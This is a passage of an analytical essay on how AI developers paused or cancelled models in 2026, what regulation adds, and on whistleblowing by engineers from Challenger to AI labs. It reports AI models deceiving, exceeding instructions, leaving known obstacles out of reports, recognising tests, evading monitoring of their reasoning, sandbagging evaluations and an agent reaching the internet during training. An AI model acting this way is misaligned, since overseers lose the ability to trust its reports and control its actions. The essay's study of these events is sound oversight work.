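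OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI could justify this decision without the model reaching a framework threshold for a dangerous ability. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

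OpenAI arguably lost little by cancelling GPT-6.1. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, some seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI's pauses will not mean much if it can train most of a successor model in about a week. But a company that expects to lose only a few weeks has less reason to release a faulty model, so being able to replace a model quickly may also make restraint easier.

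It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem. One of its complaints about GPT-6.1 was how the model reported its work to users. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the new model's results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders would need GPT-6.1's results on the same tests to know.

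### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic had incidents of its own in the summer, and in a post on 31 August it described pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. No incident prompted its announcements of 30 November, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on advanced AI and described steps the company was taking without such a law.

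Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights before it trained the next generation. According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches reports that the company is also holding back some newer models from general release until it can detect misuse better.

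Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research that aims to make later models more capable. The company may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.

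Some outside evidence supports his concern. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

How much a wait slows the company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 14/s days with the new one, so it loses:

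14 × (1 − 1/s) days

If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the wait delays the company's research by about 2.3 days, or by seven days if the model doubles the speed. It makes sense for the delay to grow with the model's effect on research speed, but even seven days is a short time in which to discover that a model is dangerous. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay research by 30 to 45 days if the model doubled its speed.

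At both companies the leaders made these decisions. The evidence, the cost and what outsiders could check varied much more.

| | Evidence the company gave | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's August pause** | A real break-in, and doubts about Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | The break-in, which METR studied, but not which runs stopped |
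| **OpenAI's September pause** | An agent reached the internet during training | Weeks of work on its best models | Little beyond OpenAI's own reports |
| **Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra** | Poor results on alignment tests | About seven weeks without a new Astra | That the model did not come out |
| **Anthropic's pretraining delay** | No incident, but security and alignment below a new standard | At least six weeks | A similar statement to investors, but not the dates |
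| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | AI is speeding up AI research | Perhaps two to seven days per model | Nothing, unless evaluators see which jobs use the model |

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

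Other frameworks have similar clauses. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's framework, whether the company adopts some protections depends on whether other developers adopt them too.

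The release threshold was one in 1,000 for a system with a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 999. Suppose a rival's system will cause 900 of those 999 units of harm whatever the company does. The company's release can then add only 99, so its threshold rises to one in 100.

The calculation is correct, but the 900 is the company's own guess, and the company gains by guessing high. The release may also do more harm than the company thinks, by giving criminals a second tool or encouraging a third company to release its system too. Each developer can end up justifying its release by citing the others. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment publicly is a useful check because it gives the rival and independent experts a chance to dispute the claim.

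Anthropic's November delay did not depend on what its rivals did, so a company can restrain itself without having promised to. But a promise lets customers, employees and governments see when the company has broken it. When Anthropic decides case by case, these groups learn about its delays but seldom about the times it considered a delay and went ahead.

### Can anyone verify a delay?

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the dates of Anthropic's delay, and points out that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

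Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay in a filing of 26 October, which listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to its business. This partly answers the criticism, because a false statement in such a document can lead to lawsuits, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press. The rise is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay would hurt the company, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

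Amodei replies that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He has also said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than a delay alone. Amodei agrees with his critics that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

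Evaluators inside the company could check the dates of a training run and whether anyone used a new model for capability research during the 14 days. But when METR had this kind of access at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public therefore had to trust METR's judgment of material it could not see, though that is still better than having to trust the company's own account.

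Some critics think better access would not address the main problem. Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. In the Science Media Centre's roundup, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford calls for independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to write enforceable rules and thinks talk of slowing down has changed little.

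### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes a voluntary policy binding, but the company still writes the policy and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The fine is also tiny for a company like OpenAI, which was seeking investment in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

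*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends this approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The report accepts that California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. One of its many contributors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI.

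New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's law adds outside audits, which could reveal whether a company follows its framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, test them, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. These powers are much less useful against dangers that arise during training. The White House accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but signing it was voluntary.

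The federal law that Amodei wants would let an agency block models that lack adequate safeguards. It would also require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He says states should be free to go further in most areas. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. After it leaked, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise the part about state laws. Amodei's essay is closer than the draft to what critics have asked for, but it is not yet a bill.

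### What the testers still have to decide

Even a regulator with the power to block a model would depend on people who can interpret the model's test results, and those people often disagree. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology, scores had fallen slightly on the tests for the High level and risen slightly on those for the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found improvements on some tests and declines on others, and two leading experts considered the model weak at coming up with threats.

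A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not prompt it well, or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz thinks sandbagging best explains GPT-6.2's results in biology. His evidence is indirect, but OpenAI cannot easily prove him wrong. Transformer quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI admits that it would probably be unable to catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

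A tester's suspicion that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, matters more under a "cannot rule out" rule. If a company needs proof of danger before it acts, she has nothing to report, but if it has to rule danger out, she can report that a low score does not do so. Managers set the threshold and decide about the release, but they usually see a summary, and the tester chooses whether to write "no sign of the ability" or "no sign of the ability, in tests the model may have recognised". She should also record how hard the team tried to get the model to succeed, which results it threw out and why, and what the outside evaluators found when they disagreed.

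Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits for the testers to agree may build them too late. OpenAI has not concluded that any of its models has reached the Critical level in biology, but it has begun preparing for one that does by working through four scenarios of how someone might use it.

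## What an engineer who objects can do

Even if a tester records every doubt she has about a model, her managers may still release it. She can then take the matter to someone more senior, refuse to do the work, resign, or tell the public. Each option generally requires a greater personal sacrifice than the one before it.

| | Usual cost to her | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
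| **Raise it inside** | Annoyed managers, perhaps a lost promotion | A correction before any harm | Managers can ignore her |
| **Refuse the task** | A reprimand or dismissal | A delay, and a record that somebody refused | A colleague can do the task |
| **Resign** | Salary, shares and colleagues | An end to her own part in the work | She loses access and influence |
| **Speak publicly** | Possibly her career, and a lawsuit | Pressure from customers, journalists and lawmakers | Outsiders may be unable to judge her claims |

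How the options rank in personal risk depends on the engineer's circumstances. Parnas both resigned and spoke publicly over the missile shield, but he had a university post to return to. Whistleblowing, which means disclosing a danger or wrong to someone outside the normal chain of command, can also carry fairly little personal risk if the person stays anonymous.

### The night before the Challenger launch

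The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 used the two least demanding options. They worked for Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah that built the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, pressure opened the joint slightly, and the first ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup, but by the end of 1982 NASA had recognised that it might not seal either, and that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle.

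Engineers first found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and they found more damaged rings after later flights. The worst leak past the joints' first rings came in January 1985, on a flight that launched with the joints at 53°F (12°C), and it left soot between the rings. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, suspected that the cold had made the rubber too stiff to move quickly. In July he warned the company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to improve the seals, but its members complained that they couldn't get the people and materials they needed, and NASA kept flying.

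On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight, and Thiokol's engineers calculated that the rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson explained the danger, and Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the damage did not seem to depend on temperature. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

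Thiokol's staff in Utah left the call to talk privately. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again, but a senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then agreed to recommend launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so one of the managers in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

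Boisjoly later told a presidential commission that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. NASA had previously required Thiokol to show that its boosters were ready to fly.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. They had compared only the flights with damaged rings, and these were spread across warm and cool days. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was:

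7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

That is about one in 300. The figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results, but the evidence is still easily strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from the record of earlier flights that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F.

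### How the damage became normal

After years of studying NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people had mostly followed the rules before the disaster. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Each time engineers saw unexpected damage to a ring, they analysed it and ran tests. They found, for example, that a ring would still seal with much deeper erosion than any flight had caused. They recorded the risk as acceptable, and the next review started from that judgment, so worse damage had to be compared only with the damage they had already accepted.

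The original design allowed no erosion, but by 1985 engineers and managers treated some erosion as routine, without making any decision that looked reckless to them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Her account also helps explain the conference call. Thiokol had certified the joint as safe for years, so NASA expected numbers from anyone who wanted to reverse that judgment. Boisjoly could say that cold was bad for the seal but not how bad. The account is less convincing as an excuse for the managers. They may have had good reason not to worry in 1984, but on 27 January the people who knew the seals best were telling them to stop.

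Similar habits can form around learning systems. When OpenAI's staff let the agents' run continue in June 2026, a month had passed since colleagues first saw a message board, and nobody had been hurt in that time. To guard against this, a developer could list before a test what would count as unacceptable, then compare each surprise with that list instead of with the previous surprise.

### When speaking out is a duty

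After Thiokol's managers overruled him, Boisjoly did not call a journalist or the astronauts. The philosopher Richard De George proposed five conditions in the 1980s for deciding whether someone in his position should. An engineer may go public if the first three are met, and must do so if all five are:

1. The product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
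3. She has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

Boisjoly had no time to reach the board and little hope of persuading an outsider to stop a launch about twelve hours away, so De George's conditions would not have obliged him to try. That seems fair to Boisjoly, although the astronauts would surely have wanted to know about his concerns.

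The fourth condition is the hardest to meet when a risk is uncertain, because De George wanted evidence that the danger was likely as well as serious. Even the best analysis of the O-rings might have put the chance of disaster at only 13 per cent. That isn't likely in the ordinary sense, but it is far too great a risk to take to avoid a few days' delay. The difficulty is greater for AI. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the release threshold is one in 1,000. The risk is fifty times the threshold, but she still expects the release to go well, so she can't honestly try to convince an observer that a catastrophe is likely. Better evidence may come only after people have been harmed.

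De George's condition could be weakened to require the engineer to show only that the company lacks evidence of safety it ought to have. Boisjoly could have shown this, because no shuttle had launched with its joints colder than 53°F. An AI tester could show that a safety case relies on tests the model may have recognised as tests. But a weaker condition would produce more false accusations, which would harm the employer and its customers. A confidential report to a regulator, who can check it, could reasonably require less evidence than a public accusation.

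Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought theories like De George's were wrong about why people should speak. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he pointed out that whistleblowers seldom prevent harm and usually suffer badly for trying. He based the duty on complicity instead. A person must reveal what she has learned at work if her organisation is doing serious moral wrong and her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. The duty applies only if she is also justified in believing both things. Davis's main example was Boisjoly's testimony after the disaster. It could not save the crew, but if he had kept quiet, his work would have helped Thiokol give a misleading account of what happened.

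Davis's theory, too, is hard to apply to uncertain risks, because people may disagree about whether a company that gambles in good faith is doing wrong. It is much easier to apply to deception. If a company announces that its tests found nothing worrying, a tester who knows that they found a problem doesn't need to predict a catastrophe to know that she is helping to mislead people. The theory also places few obligations on anyone who has stopped contributing, so an engineer might end her complicity by resigning quietly, which would not help the people in danger.

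### Staying or leaving the Manhattan Project

Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to choose between staying to argue and leaving. James Franck stayed. When he joined the project's Chicago laboratory, he had asked for the right to give senior officials his views on using the bomb. In June 1945 he and six colleagues argued in the Franck Report that an unannounced attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

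Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb program, he asked to go home to Britain. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was really leaving, so his departure could not influence them. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

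Neither man changed how the United States used the bomb. Franck's group at least reached people close to the decision, and one of its members, Eugene Rabinowitch, went on to co-found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where the argument continued after the war. Unlike most of his colleagues, Rotblat noticed when his reason for doing dangerous work no longer applied, and he stopped. He wrote in 1985 that many others stayed because they were curious about the science.

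An engineer at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a wartime report that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic* published his letter in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He added that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". His refusal was mostly valuable as a public example, since others could do the mathematics and it probably did little to slow missile development. As a professor at MIT, he also risked less by refusing than a junior engineer would have.

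### The AI researchers who left and those who stayed

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023, at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. People listened because he was famous and had little left to gain.

Most of the researchers who resigned in 2026 were much less well known. Jacob Coxon had researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

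Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors.

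Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation a week after Coxon. According to DNA India (2026), he wanted companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate their work. His former colleague Josh Engels had already left to join METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Joining METR is a middle course between staying and leaving, since its staff sometimes study models and incidents from inside the companies.

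The usual argument for staying is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among those who build it. Suppose ten people in a team of 40 would oppose a reckless release. If five of them resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't oppose it, the opposition falls from a quarter of the team to an eighth. People who stay also keep access to the models they want to make safe. At least one senior employee, Hubinger, has criticised his company's prospects in public and kept his job.

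But employees of every company can make the same argument about their rivals, and it doesn't establish when to stop. A researcher could easily find a reason to stay after each new disappointment, much as NASA's engineers accepted each new kind of damage. She could avoid this by deciding beforehand what would make her leave, and telling a colleague. For example, she might resign if the company trained a stronger model while its monitors still missed most of the sabotage that testers attempted.

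By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, rather than just slow down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, though some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

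One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is right, because the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was never meant for release. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but not of how many employees share the fears. The sources were unnamed, and readers cannot inspect the tests they described. Anonymity protected the sources but made it harder to meet anything like De George's evidence condition. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

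### Why ordinary whistleblower laws miss these dangers

Most American laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover reports that an employer has broken the law. They can protect an engineer who reports fraud, but may not protect one who reports that her employer is training a dangerous model, because doing so may be legal. Under professional codes, engineers should report dangers to the public, but an engineer who is fired for doing so cannot use a code to get her job back.

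Contracts can also keep people quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the story. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements where these barred criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. This last request resembles De George's third condition.

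Sayidali and colleagues note that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. A federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the government. Most state laws protect only people who report violations of law, though New York's is an exception.

California's SB 53 and a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would both protect some warnings about lawful but dangerous work.

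| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **Which dangers count** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
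| **Whom they may tell** | State and federal authorities, and certain people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and certain people inside the company |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Not yet law |

#### California's SB 53

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) sets out the narrow definition of a protected employee, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. A person who maintained the package service at OpenAI might have been among the first to notice the agents' messages, but assessing safety risks was probably not her job. California's general law would still protect her if she reported a crime or another violation.

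The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm to Hugging Face was probably far smaller. An employee could argue that the same weakness might later lead to a catastrophe, but she would risk losing her job if a court disagreed.

The law does more for people who report inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel and, according to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025), update the employee every month on their response to the report and regularly give officers and directors a summary. Such a channel might have carried the warnings of May and June past the staff on call. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the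 law with requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects and weakened safeguards its critics had wanted.

#### The federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate. To be protected, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that her company was failing to respond properly to a danger. This condition is much easier to meet than De George's, and better suited to uncertain risks. If her employer punished her, the bill would entitle her to her old job, twice her lost pay, and damages. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

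She would still have to describe a specific danger. A warning that the agents may escape through the package service would probably qualify, but a general fear of what a much more capable model might do probably would not. The bill also does not cover statements to journalists or on social media, so it would not have protected Coxon if he had posted his public warning while still employed.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy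 Roundup*, 2026). If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the protections again.

### What happens to people who speak up

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had revealed 17 per cent of them. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, that person reportedly was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This is alarming, but the study covers only frauds that became public. It leaves out employees who persuaded a manager to fix a problem and went back to work, so it provides little evidence about the risks of raising a concern within the company.

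They also found that employees revealed a much larger share of the frauds in healthcare than in other industries. In healthcare, the government often pays whistleblowers part of the money it recovers. The federal AI bill offers no such reward. Paying for warnings about AI would be difficult because a warning that prevents a disaster recovers no money.

Retaliation is also hard to prove in any one case. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty may be enough to discourage her former coworkers from speaking up.

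It is just as hard to tell how often disclosures work. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after Kokotajlo's refusal became public, a clear but narrow success. Coxon's effect is less certain. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that alarm about AI grew after he resigned, while senators were discussing a law requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. But other AI leaders were calling for a slowdown at the same time, and President Trump suggested that he would not sign such a law. Nolan links the companies' pauses in training partly to growing concern among their employees, including the July letter, but the break-ins themselves were an obvious reason to pause.

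After the Challenger disaster, McDonald told the presidential commission that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, and Boisjoly gave it his memos. Thiokol moved both men to lesser roles. After members of Congress protested, McDonald got his authority back and led the redesign of the joint. The redesigned joint never caused an accident. Colleagues and neighbours shunned Boisjoly, who left the company and lectured on engineering ethics. His July 1985 memo had not stopped the launch, but because he had put the warning in writing, the commission could see that Thiokol's managers had known of the danger six months before the crew died.
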